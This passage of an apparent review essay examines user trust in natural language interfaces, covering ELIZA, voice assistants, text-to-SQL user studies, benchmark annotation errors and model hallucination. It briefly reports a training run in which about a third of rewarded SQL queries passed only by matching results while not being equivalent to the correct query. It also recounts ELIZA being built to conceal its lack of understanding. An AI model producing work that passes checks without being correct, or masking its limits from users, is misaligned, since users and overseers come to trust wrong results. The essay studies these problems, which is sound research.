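In a passage that Thompson quotes, Harris argued that only users, not outsiders, could decide whether a system gave inappropriate responses rarely enough to be practical. Thompson agreed, partly because of her own research on machine translation. Linguists had judged as little as 35% of the output acceptable, while users had accepted up to 90%, because their knowledge of the subject helped them get what they needed from clumsy text.

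This argument is convincing about awkward answers but less so about wrong ones. Users can judge how often a system annoys them, but they cannot count errors they do not notice, so a low rate of complaints could mean either that the system is accurate or that its errors are hard to see.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues later attributed the limited success of such products largely to competition from forms and graphical screens. The field studies suggest that the effort of setting up a system was a problem too. The New York project needed a lot of help from language specialists to set up one application, and nobody could say how long it would take to adapt a system to its users or whether the process would ever end. Formal languages were also easier to learn than their critics had assumed. In Regensburg, students with less than seven hours of training translated questions from a typical school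 session into a formal language with an error rate of 5 to 11%, close to the main teacher's rate with USL.

### Giving up or believing too much

The field studies contain more evidence of people giving up on these systems than of people trusting them too much. The people in the following examples did not assume that a program was competent because it used English. The employee at the service department would not tolerate a system that failed on half his questions. The New York intermediaries chose SQL when they could, and the researchers doubted that middle managers would have the patience for a system that failed so often.

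In White Plains and Mannheim, by contrast, the systems worked well enough for people to keep using them. The main teacher in Mannheim asked thousands of questions over more than a year, and a planner in White Plains used TQA to check figures for a report. If early users overtrusted their systems, it was probably in cases like these, where most answers were right and people used them for real work. But nobody later checked the answers these users had accepted, so we can't tell from the records whether they trusted the systems too much.

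Thompson thought the best sign of satisfaction was whether a person used the system again, and she called for long-term studies of this. Such studies would distinguish useful systems from frustrating ones, but they might not detect overtrust, because a user who has believed a wrong answer has no reason to stop using the system.

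## Trust in machines before language models

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, had become the standard example of overtrust more than a decade before Tennant tested PLANES. It held typed conversations but had no database and looked up no facts. The stories about its users are still famous, but they are weaker evidence than readers might assume.

### How ELIZA kept a conversation going

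*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that scanned each sentence for keywords. Each keyword had rules for splitting the sentence and building a reply from the pieces. In "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA could find "you" and "me", discard the words before "you", and put the remaining word into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

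TQA stopped when it could not parse a question, but ELIZA had a reply for almost any statement. ELIZA therefore rarely failed visibly, even though it could not look anything up or work anything out. Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding.

ELIZA's best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who encourages patients to keep talking. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users likewise imagined a reason for its questions, and then credited the program with background knowledge and insight.

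Weizenbaum also described how such a belief could survive a strange reply. People make generous assumptions about a conversational partner and keep them as long as they can make the replies fit. An odd reply may even raise their opinion of the partner if they invent a clever explanation for it. The belief collapses only when the explanations become too elaborate or contradict each other. On this account, users can notice that a reply is odd without counting it as an error.

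### The evidence about ELIZA's users

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper contains very little evidence about what users believed. He reported that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but did not say how many there were or how anyone had tried to convince them. He suggested an experiment in which researchers would make ELIZA systematically worse to find the point at which people stopped believing that a person was typing the replies, but he reported no results from such an experiment.

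Weizenbaum (1967) told the most famous story in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding.

Later accounts often leave out the instructions that Weizenbaum describes in the same paper. He told people about to use DOCTOR for the first time to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never leave that role. The replies quickly got worse if they left it. People who then addressed the program as a psychiatrist were partly following these instructions. Weizenbaum does not record whether his secretary received them.

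Weizenbaum drew much stronger conclusions in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He describes three reactions that shocked him, in a passage that Grimm (2023) reads out in *012 Computer Power and Human Reason*. Some practising psychiatrists thought DOCTOR could grow into an almost fully automatic form of therapy. People who used it became emotionally involved and treated it as a person. Others believed that ELIZA had shown a general solution to the problem of getting computers to understand language, although he had tried to say in his paper that no such solution was possible.

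Weizenbaum also recalled that when he suggested he might record everyone's conversations with the program overnight, people accused him of wanting to spy on their intimate thoughts. He took this as further evidence of emotional involvement, and concluded that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

A desire for privacy is a simpler explanation for both stories. A person writing a diary does not believe that the paper understands, but would still object to an employer reading it. The secretary and the people who complained of spying wanted to keep their words from Weizenbaum, which does not show what they thought of the program. The psychiatrists are better evidence of a mistaken belief about what the technology could do. Yet in the passage Weizenbaum quotes, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote that the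 program needed further work before clinical use, though they also imagined one computer system handling several hundred patients an hour.

Historians have found that the published record of ELIZA is less reliable than it looks. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) compares versions of the conversation that Weizenbaum printed as typical, in which a young woman discusses her boyfriend and her parents. She hopes to get along with her father in a version from March 1965, but with her mother in the published one. Hand-edited copies in the archive indicate that somebody tidied the text before publication. Later writers have often assumed that this woman was Weizenbaum's secretary, but the sources do not establish this. Berry and Ciston's research group discussed whether the women were fictional or composites of several users, but Berry and Ciston consider it clear that the secretary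 did use ELIZA. In August 2024 they added that they were now fairly certain of her name.

These anecdotes are at most evidence that people attributed understanding to a program that had none. None of them involves reliance on a wrong answer, because DOCTOR told users nothing about the world that they could check or act on. But Weizenbaum warned in 1966 that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that if a program could so easily create an illusion of understanding, it might also create an illusion of sound judgment.

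### Revealing misunderstanding

Weizenbaum thought a useful program, unlike DOCTOR, would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that users could correct them. By 1967 he had replaced the original ELIZA with a version that could calculate and store facts. In one session, a user gave it formulas for the areas of a circle and a sphere, told it that the radius of a ball was 10, and asked for the ball's area. The program had no definition of a ball yet, so it proposed treating the ball as a circle, and the user refused. It then proposed a sphere, the user agreed, and it printed an area of about 1,257.

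If the program had chosen the circle without asking, it would have printed about 314, a quarter of the right figure. A user who did not know roughly what to expect could easily have believed it. Like the paraphrases in PLANES and RENDEZVOUS, the question about the circle gave the user a chance to catch the mistake before seeing a number. When the user later stated that a globe was a sphere, the program had the facts it needed and calculated the globe's area without asking.

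### Shneiderman's objection

By the early 1990s, the worry about ELIZA had become a general argument against natural language interfaces. Long (1994), in *Natural Language as an Interface Style*, attributes this argument particularly to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Shneiderman argued in 1992 that such interfaces lead people to think the computer is more intelligent than it is. They then expect too much of it, which makes its limits harder to learn and its failures more disappointing. He also objected that conversation makes poor use of a computer, which can display information many times faster than a person can type commands.

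This argument is mainly about coverage. It implies that users will ask for too much and be disappointed when the system fails, which assumes that they notice the failure. It doesn't establish that they will believe wrong answers.

In reply, Long cites an experiment by Brennan and Ohaeri (1994). People typed requests to what appeared to be a computer, but a hidden person operated it. The messages they got back came in three styles: telegraphic phrases, full sentences, and full sentences in which the computer referred to itself with words such as "I". People who received the "I" messages addressed the computer as "you" twice as often as the others. They also wrote more, took longer over the task, and used more polite phrases and indirect requests.

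But they did not rate the computer as more intelligent. Ratings were similar in all three groups, and nobody seemed to think the computer had general knowledge beyond the task. Social behaviour towards a machine is therefore an unreliable sign of what someone believes about it, which is another reason to treat the ELIZA stories cautiously.

Long concluded that natural language can work as well as any other kind of interface if it does not make people expect too much. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because all three groups typed ordinary language. Comparing them shows the effect of saying "I" and of full sentences, but not whether people would have thought a menu system less intelligent. The experiment also measured opinions of the computer, and people can have a modest opinion of a program in general but still believe a particular answer it gives.

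Other studies in Long's review suggest that people do adjust to machines. Oviatt (1994) found that people stumbled over their words less often when speaking to a computer than to another person, which Long took as a sign that they expected less of the computer and spoke more carefully. In an experiment by Zoltan-Ford (1991), people picked up the style of the computer's messages. They wrote more when its messages were long, and found its vocabulary easier to copy when its messages were short. People conformed more when the system accepted only its own vocabulary and phrase length, although it rejected some of their early attempts.

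Designers can use this to answer part of Shneiderman's objection. If a program writes only in words and constructions that it can also interpret, its users will tend to write that way too. PLANES did not meet this condition because it could not interpret its own paraphrases. The method teaches people which wordings a system accepts, but not which of its answers are true. Zoltan-Ford's users also preferred freedom in wording, and satisfaction rose with practice only among those whose system accepted any wording.

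### Voice assistants and the tasks people gave up

Apple released Siri in 2011, and for the first time large numbers of people could try speaking to a general-purpose assistant. Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 self-described regular users of such assistants for *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016). Ten used Siri, five used Google Now and one used Microsoft's Cortana, with two people using more than one assistant. The interviews took place by telephone or Skype between November 2014 and February 2015.

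All but one of the users had started by playing with the assistant, often by looking for the jokes its makers had built in. This helped them get to know it but was a poor guide to how it would handle real work. One woman found that Siri "nailed the jokes" but did not seem to understand her other requests. A prewritten joke is no evidence that an assistant can book cinema tickets, and users cannot tell from a reply whether it was prewritten.

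Half of the 14 users said they did not know what their assistant could do. Some felt overwhelmed by the possibilities, while others assumed that it could do very little. People with less technical knowledge tended to expect more at first and were more likely to blame themselves when something went wrong. Some felt stupid. People with more technical knowledge expected less, blamed the technology, and tended to keep trying other wordings.

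Most users lost trust in Siri quickly, usually after it had failed at an important task two to six times. Many then used it only for simple jobs such as setting reminders. One man stopped asking Siri to book cinema tickets after several failures. Several people would not let an assistant make a telephone call because it might embarrass them by ringing the wrong person. Two frequent users were more forgiving. They had spent time testing what the assistant could do, and one hoped to use it with his clients, who had physical and mental health problems.

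These users expected too much at first and then lowered their expectations, perhaps too far. They could do so because they saw most of the failures they described. For example, they all considered it a failure when the assistant offered a web search instead of an answer. They were also reluctant to try complicated tasks if they could not confirm the result on a screen. The interviews are less informative about errors that users did not notice and so could not describe. The 14 had also volunteered as regular users, so the study probably missed many people who had tried an assistant once and stopped using it.

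In *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?*, Moore (2016) cites an international survey in which 13% of respondents used a voice assistant such as Siri every day. Another 46% had tried one once and given up, mainly because of inaccuracy and a lack of privacy.

### The habitability gap

Moore explained this low use with a curve that he credited to Mike Phillips. As designers make a speech system more flexible, it becomes more usable until users no longer know what they can and cannot say, and then usability collapses. Moore called this drop a "habitability gap". Users can learn the limits of a system that accepts a few fixed commands, and a system that accepted everything would have no limits to learn, so the gap lies between these extremes. The curve is an illustration, not a plot of usability measurements.

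Moore thought designers made the problem worse by giving assistants natural human voices, which suggest that the rest of the system is equally capable. He recommended matching the whole design to its weakest component, so a machine with a limited grasp of language should sound like a machine. Some designers replied that people would get used to a human voice. Moore answered that this takes long exposure, while first encounters strongly affect whether people use the system again.

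Moore also suggested, more pessimistically, that a machine may not be able to use only part of language. People understand each other partly because they share bodies, experiences and assumptions about what others are thinking. If language depends on all this, a general-purpose talking assistant might be impossible, and talking machines might work only in narrow fields with experienced users. Moore saw some hope in conversations between unequal partners, such as adults and small children or native and non-native speakers. Watt had used a conversation between a native and a non-native speaker to show how hard it is to stay within someone else's English. Moore pointed out that both speakers adjust as they go, because each can see when the other has not understood.

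Language model assistants have since become more capable than pessimists expected. But in closing the gap between what users expected and what assistants could do, they also eliminated many of the failures from which Luger and Sellen's interviewees had learned to expect less.

### Calibration and resolution

Research on trust in automation developed around machines that do not converse, such as the controls of an industrial plant or an aircraft. The person in charge has to decide when to let them run and when to take over. Lee and See's 2004 review of this field treats trust as part of a loop in which trust influences whether people rely on a machine, relying on it affects what they see of its performance, and what they see changes their trust.

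Someone who stops using a machine gets little further evidence about it, so their distrust may outlast the fault that caused it. The man who gave up on booking cinema tickets with Siri would not have found out if it had later gained that ability. Similarly, users in New York seldom retried features that had been repaired.

Lee and See argue that people can base their trust in a machine on what it does, how it works or why its designers built it. A planner who has checked a column of TQA's figures has evidence of what the system does, but a person who infers competence from a machine's fluent English or human voice is guessing how it works.

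They also distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in the machine's capability. Suppose a system answers 95% of questions about addresses correctly but only 60% of questions about land ownership. A user who trusts it equally on both has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is about right for the system overall.

### Measuring reliance with two answers

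Researchers can measure whether people accept a system's right answers and reject its wrong ones by asking each person to answer a question alone, showing them the system's advice, and then letting them answer again. The researchers have to know the correct answer to every question.

The informative cases are those in which the person's first answer differs from the advice. If the question has only two possible answers, exactly one of the two must be right. Researchers can then calculate two separate rates:

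- reliance on right advice = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice
- reliance on wrong advice = right first answers changed to match wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Ideally the first rate would be 100% and the second 0%. If the two are equal, the person is no more likely to accept good advice than bad.

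In this invented example, two people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Alone, each gets 60 right. The system gets 80 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. It therefore gives right advice after 32 of each person's 40 wrong answers, and wrong advice after 12 of their 60 right ones. In the other 56 cases, the advice matches the person's first answer, and neither person changes their answer. Afterwards, both correctly estimate that the system is right 80% of the time.

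| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the system's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Changed answers after conflicting advice | 33 of 44 | 33 of 44 |
| Reliance on right advice | 24 of 32 (75%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Reliance on wrong advice | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Right answers at the end | 75 | 87 |

Anna and Ben would score the same on a trust questionnaire, and they take the system's advice equally often. But Anna accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate. With the system's help she improves from 60 right answers to 75, but she would have scored 80 by copying it every time. Ben scores 87, better than either he or the system could do alone, because he usually recognises when the advice is wrong.

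In eight of the 100 cases, the person and the system give the same wrong answer. Neither rate includes these cases because the person doesn't change their answer. Anna finishes with the same answer as the system in 17 of the 20 cases where the system is wrong, and Ben does in 11, but the method counts only 9 changes for Anna and 3 for Ben.

Asking people for a first answer may also change how they behave, because it gives them something to compare with the advice and perhaps a reason to defend their own answer. Many people consult a system because they have no answer of their own. A planner in White Plains who wanted the number of dwelling units in a neighbourhood, for example, could only have guessed. For questions like that, researchers can still have the system give wrong answers and count how many people accept them, but they cannot tell how many would have been right without the system.

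### Errors that cannot correct trust

If people lower their trust when they see errors, as the voice assistant users did, their trust will follow the errors they see and not the errors the system makes. The difference is easy to calculate with the symbols from the arithmetic of silent error, where *a* is the system's accuracy and *d* the share of its failures that users notice. The true failure rate is 1 − *a*. A user who learns only from experience, and counts every answer as right unless they notice a problem, will see a failure rate of

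*d*(1 − *a*).

Users of the invented system that was right 70% of the time, who noticed 90% of its failures, would see it fail on 27% of questions. The true figure was 30%, so their picture of it would be fairly accurate. Users of the system that was right 95% of the time, who noticed only 10% of its failures, would see it fail on 0.5% of questions, when the true figure was 5%. They would be right to trust it more than the other system, but they would underestimate its failure rate by a factor of ten.

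More experience does not correct the users' estimate. After 10,000 questions, users of the more accurate system would have seen about five failures per thousand, the same rate as after the first 1,000, and would only be more confident in the wrong figure. If that confidence led them to check less, *d* would fall and the system would seem even better. They would need evidence from outside their own use to correct the figure, such as a colleague finding a mistake or a published test.

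The calculation assumes that people keep an accurate count of the failures they notice, but they may not. Weizenbaum expected some users to explain odd replies away, which would make the apparent failure rate even lower. Luger and Sellen's interviewees made up their minds after a handful of failures, which could make it too high. Users who see a system decline some questions might also conclude that it answers only when its confidence is high.

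Designers therefore face an awkward choice between revealing errors and keeping users' trust. By the same arithmetic, if the more accurate system marked every wrong answer so that users noticed it, the failure rate they saw would rise from 0.5% to 5%. Users would probably report less trust in the system, even though it made no more mistakes than before and their trust now matched its accuracy more closely.

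## User studies of database interfaces built on language models

A language model can write a query that runs perfectly and still gives the wrong answer. Suppose a bookshop keeps this invented table of orders:

| order | placed | paid | amount | refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March | March | 40 | no |
| 2 | March | March | 60 | yes |
| 3 | March | April | 100 | no |

The manager asks, "What were our sales in March?" A model could reasonably write this query, which returns 200:

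```
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE placed = 'March'
```

It could also write this one, which returns 140:

```
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE placed = 'March'
AND refunded = 'no'
```

The right total depends on whether the shop counts refunded orders as sales, and the table doesn't record that. If the shop leaves them out, the answer is 140, and a model could miss it in several ways:

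| Mistake | What the query does | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Missing filter | Includes the refunded order | 200 |
| Wrong column | Uses the month of payment, which drops order 3 | 40 |
| Wrong join | Links orders to a list of books sold; order 3 had two books, so its amount counts twice | 240 |
| Different meaning of "sales" | Adds up all money received in March | 100 |

A manager with a rough idea of the month's business might doubt 40, but could easily believe any of the others.

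Some query mistakes do not affect the answer at first. *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in August 2026, includes a query for how much one customer spends on an average book order. The query averages item prices instead of order totals, so it returns the right figure only because each of the customer's orders contains one item. It would return a wrong figure once the customer bought two books together. In a pilot training run, about a third of the queries that earned a reward for returning the right result were not fully equivalent to the correct query. A user who checked such a result by hand would find it correct, and might then save the query and use it again.

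### Hand-written SQL against a language model

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) compared people who used a language model with people who wrote their own SQL. The 20 participants were analysts and graduate students who knew some SQL, recruited through a freelancing website and paid a fixed $100 each. Ten used a commercial product built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and ten wrote queries in the standard editor of Snowflake, a commercial database platform.

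All participants received the same 12 questions about books, world geography and American legislators, taken from BIRD, a public text-to-SQL benchmark. Each question came with a hint that named the relevant columns and operations, so participants had much less to figure out than they would in their jobs. The product suggested tables, wrote a query and displayed it. Before running the query, participants could edit it, ask for another or request changes in a chat window.

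| | Language model | Hand-written SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
| Correct | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Wrong, with a plausible result | 34 | 26 |
| Wrong, with an error, an empty result or no answer | 27 | 15 |
| Wrong, unclear which | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The time saving is fairly well established, at 31% per question in the main analysis. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the data are compatible with anything from a 39-point loss to a 2-point gain for the language model. One person's session in the language model group timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and without it the group scored 50%.

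Silent errors were common in both groups. Excluding the session that timed out, they made up 34 of the 54 wrong answers (63%) with the language model and 26 of the 43 (60%) with hand-written SQL. People who write their own queries also get plausible wrong totals, so the language model did not create the problem, but its users submitted somewhat more silent errors overall.

The PLANES students mostly knew when they had failed. In this study, more than a quarter of the language model group's submissions were wrong but plausible, and people often had no sign that anything was wrong. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, especially since PLANES made the students approve a paraphrase first.

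One question was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten language model users submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name. It also counted people surnamed Adams, such as Douglas Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21. The figure of 21 is debatable, because it includes Adam-Troy Castro, whom a literal reading of the hint excludes. Six participants followed the hint literally, five of whom were writing their own SQL. If their answers count as correct, the gap between the groups widens to 47% for language model users against 68% for those writing their own SQL.

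### How people checked and repaired queries

Participants talked as they worked, but only 11 recordings were clear enough to analyze, four from the language model group and seven from the group that wrote its own SQL. People who wrote their own SQL usually explored the tables before starting. Two of the four language model users looked at columns mostly after the model had produced a query.

When something went wrong, people using a language model tended to keep the query and adjust it. One of them disabled part of a query to test the inner part on its own. People writing SQL by hand were more likely to suspect that they had started from the wrong table and begin again. These are selected episodes from a few recordings, so they do not show how common each approach was.

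One language model user said, "Okay yes, the query given by the AI is correct", then verified it. Such remarks were a poor guide to accuracy. People in the language model group got 57% of questions right when they had said something positive while working and 38% when they had not, but with so few recordings this difference could easily be due to chance. In the other group, the figures were 65% and 67%. Confusion was a better guide. Language model users got 31% right when they sounded confused and 67% when they did not.

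Most of the errors do not seem to come from haste. Both groups spent longer on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right, and they looked at the tables or columns on nearly every question. But they were paid a fixed amount, so they had little reason to look for a mistake in a plausible answer.

The product did not record the model's first query for each question. A wrong final answer could therefore have come from a model error that the user missed, or from a user's bad edit to a correct query. Nobody can tell how many of the model's errors the users caught, either.

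An earlier version of the paper reported results on trust and workload, and its accuracy comparison had the opposite result. The researchers later found no data from the questionnaire and could not trace the accuracy figures, so they withdrew both sets of results and regraded every query. Anyone who cites the study for users' trust in the product is relying on withdrawn results.

### Tools for finding errors

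Ipeirotis and Zheng review several earlier tools built to help people check generated queries. These tools are now mostly of historical interest because the models that wrote the queries were much weaker.

In 2021, Narechania and colleagues tested DIY, which split a query into steps and showed the result of each on a small sample of the data. Users could edit the sample to see how the results changed. In the bookshop, the sample would expose the double counting only if it included an order for more than one book. Some participants had trouble following the explanations of joins, the step where this mistake occurs.

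Ning and colleagues (2024) asked people to repair incorrect SQL queries with the help of a step-by-step explanation, a diagram or a dialogue. None of these made people significantly faster or more accurate overall than editing the SQL directly. The dialogue was the least popular and often introduced new errors. Non-experts found the step-by-step explanation more useful than experts did. The tools did little to help users confirm that a repair had worked.

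SQLucid explains each query in ordinary language and highlights which words correspond to which part of the SQL. In a 2024 study with 30 participants, people completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP, which asked them to confirm columns and conditions. Their average confidence rose in the same order, from 3.8 out of 7 with MISP to 5.3 with DIY and 6.4 with SQLucid. These averages do not show whether participants were less confident about the answers they got wrong.

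All these tools show the user more about the query than just the final figure. Someone who cannot read SQL depends entirely on the explanation, and has to know enough about the subject to see what it leaves out. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined how business users judged data analyses by an AI system. Most failed to notice that the system had ignored seasonality, which matters a great deal in marketing, when looking for peak sales. None identified the variables it should have included in a model. Some participants found no fault and said they were satisfied, while others criticized things they had misunderstood.

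Larry Harris had argued that users were the right people to judge a natural language interface because they knew their subject. But these business users sometimes failed to apply even basic knowledge of their field when they read a technical explanation. Some asked for something more concrete, such as a chart of the model's forecasts instead of a statistical measure of its error. They could at least compare a chart with what they knew about the business.

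### Accuracy in 2026

BIRD tests a system by running its query and comparing the result with that of a reference query written by a person. According to BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, data engineers and database students scored 92.96%. The table's test scores up to 2024 come from that page, the June 2026 score from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, and the August figure from Thinking Machines.

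| Date | System | Score on BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT | 39.3% |
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | 54.9% |
| July 2024 | Distillery with GPT-4o | 71.8% |
| June 2026 | Gemini-SQL2 | 80.0% |
| August 2026 | Top of the leaderboard | 82% |

Thinking Machines also reported that the best general models, such as Claude Fable 5, could score in the mid-80s. A model trained specifically for SQL reached 92.97% on a corrected set of questions by attempting each one 16 times and choosing the most common result. That matches the human score, although people were tested on the uncorrected benchmark.

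Scores can be much lower when requests build on an organisation's earlier queries. *MEM-SQL* (Du, 2026) tested six models on such requests. The models averaged 37.1% without access to the earlier queries and 50.0% with a method that let them reuse the earlier work. Much of the information a model needs, such as how a firm calculates a particular figure, may exist only in queries the firm's analysts have already written.

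### Errors in the benchmarks

Many of the reference answers are wrong. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 52.8% of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a smaller official set, and in 62.8% of the 121 questions they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder benchmark. These figures include ambiguous questions as well as incorrect queries.

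One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The reference query uses a column for "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. A Spider 2.0-Snow query about the weather near a given point swaps the latitude and longitude. People made both of these silent errors, which are the kind the benchmarks are meant to detect.

Jin and colleagues corrected the errors in a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. Scores changed by between −7% and +31% in relative terms. Some systems moved nine places in the ranking, so a buyer who had relied on the original leaderboard could have chosen badly. CHESS, for example, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

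A system loses credit for a correct answer when the benchmark's reference is wrong. A wrong query can also gain credit if its result happens to match the reference's, as with the customer whose orders each contained one book. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) found in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* that more than two thirds of apparent failures on three benchmarks came from faulty references. Current models are therefore probably more accurate on these questions than their raw scores suggest.

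The audits are also evidence that errors are hard to catch. Two people annotated BIRD's questions independently, and an expert then reviewed their work. An outside audit of Mini-Dev still found errors in 32.3% of the questions, and Jin and colleagues later found many more. If specialists looking for mistakes can miss this many, a hurried manager is unlikely to do better.

### What people ask a database

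Benchmark questions are also easier to translate into SQL than many real ones. Some benchmarks start with a finished SQL query and have someone describe it in words, which guarantees that a translation exists. For *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*, Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig (2026) instead gave 80 students in Germany a short description of a database and a problem to solve, such as choosing academic authors to work with, and asked them what they would like to know.

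The students wrote 887 questions. Dörschner and colleagues judged that 63.9% were either ambiguous or impossible to translate into SQL:

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One clear translation | 321 | |
| Ambiguous | 434 | "What are the five top paid departments?" |
| Impossible | 132 | "Which author has the best average reader rating?" |

"Top paid" could mean a department's total pay or its average, which may produce different lists. The database had no reader ratings. Students often invented such information, including word counts and reviews, because it seemed to belong with publications. Tennant had raised a similar objection around 1980, after the preliminary trials of PLANES.

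The 63.9% figure is too high as a measure of the danger to users. The researchers counted "Which publications were released in 2025?" as ambiguous because it does not specify whether to list titles, journals or both, but an extra column would mislead hardly anyone. There were 139 cases like this. In another 166 cases, the question contained a phrase such as "my keywords" that could not be understood without missing context. The researchers attributed this partly to their use of a questionnaire, and a real system might have that information.

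The more serious cases are the 137 with a vague condition, such as "old" employees, and the 111 that referred to something the database did not contain. A model that picks its own cutoff for "old" will return a list that looks ordinary. The students never saw any answers, so the study cannot show whether they would have noticed.

Some of the students answered the questionnaire again after four weeks that included lectures on SQL. Their questions were no clearer after the lectures, with 35.6% rated clear compared with 36.5% before. They did pick up the description's vocabulary at once, using its slightly unusual German word for "manager" in 84.9% of their references to managers.

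### Asking the user and declining to answer

A system that detects an ambiguity can ask the user about it. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) presents a tool that offers a series of choices, each of which rules out some possible queries. In the bookshop example, it might ask whether to include refunded orders. The 12 people who tried it were all computer science students or professionals who could read SQL. Dörschner and colleagues observed that people generally could not repair an ambiguous question unaided, and suggested that systems offer multiple-choice questions or rewordings.

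*BIRD-INTERACT* tests whether models can ask useful questions, using 600 tasks with ambiguous requests and a simulated user the model can consult. Because the user is simulated, the benchmark measures only the model's behavior. A simulated user who always knows what "sales" means will give better answers than a real manager who has never considered how refunds affect the figure.

A system can also withhold an answer that it cannot confirm. Alrashed and colleagues had a second language model check each query before the user saw the result. In one method, the model translates the SQL back into ordinary language and checks whether the restatement matches the original question. PLANES and RENDEZVOUS had shown their restatements to the user instead. In the other method, the model generates a small set of data, works out the expected answer and runs the query on the data. Together, the methods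 flagged 64% of the errors made by one of the best systems.

Suppose a system answers 85 of 100 questions correctly, and a check catches 64% of its errors but also rejects five correct answers (the five is an invented figure). The check would withhold about 10 of the 15 wrong answers, so the user would see 80 right answers, about 5 wrong ones and about 15 refusals. The share of wrong answers among those shown would fall from 15% to about 6%.

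Some methods for declining to answer also come with a guarantee that the share of wrong answers will stay below a chosen limit. They set the threshold for declining using questions with known answers, so errors in the answer key undermine the guarantee. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) used an AI audit to look for such errors and asked two hospital database engineers to check it. The engineers agreed with the AI on only 63.7% of the 113 questions it had examined. They confirmed 91.2% of the errors that the AI had flagged twice and not marked as borderline, but only 27.6% of those it had flagged less firmly. Even experts may need to debate whether an answer is wrong before anyone can certify a system's error rate.

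### Checking a more accurate system

Better models give users wrong answers less often. By the BIRD benchmark's own scoring, the error rate fell from about 61% in March 2023 to 18% in August 2026.

The errors that remain may be harder to notice. The product that Ipeirotis and Zheng tested ran each query before displaying it and rejected any that failed, but users could still receive queries that ran and were wrong. Stronger models probably also make fewer mistakes that a user would spot immediately, such as choosing an unrelated table. However, explanations, sample data and automatic checks can make a given error easier to find, especially for people who read SQL.

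None of these studies measured whether people check less as a system improves. Participants in the comparison with Snowflake checked often, but they were using an unfamiliar product for an afternoon, and it was frequently wrong. Ipeirotis and Zheng propose planting wrong queries and counting how many of them users catch. To find out whether greater accuracy makes users less likely to notice a mistake, researchers could plant the same errors in two systems, one otherwise right 70% of the time and the other 95%, and let people use them for several weeks.

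## Experiments with language model assistants that give wrong answers

Unlike TQA, a language model can produce a reply to any question, even one it has no facts about. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked three popular models for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. A plausible falsehood of this kind is usually called a hallucination. A reader who did not know Kalai would have had no reason to doubt any one of these replies.

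### Why models guess

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues proved that this stage produces errors even if every statement in the training documents is true.

Their proof connects writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the documents with an equal number of random false ones, and asks which are which. A language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and anything above a certain threshold can count as true. A model that does badly on the test must also write false statements. Roughly,

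share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share misjudged in the test.

The exact formula subtracts two corrections, which are small when false answers far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities match the documents reasonably well.

A model can judge spelling well and seldom makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If the documents never mention someone's birthday, a model cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones, and it will misjudge about half the statements in the test. The proof puts the rate of wrong answers at about twice the rate of misjudged statements, so nearly every date the model writes for that person will be wrong. The proof extends an earlier result that if 20% of the birthdays in the documents appear exactly once, the model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions.

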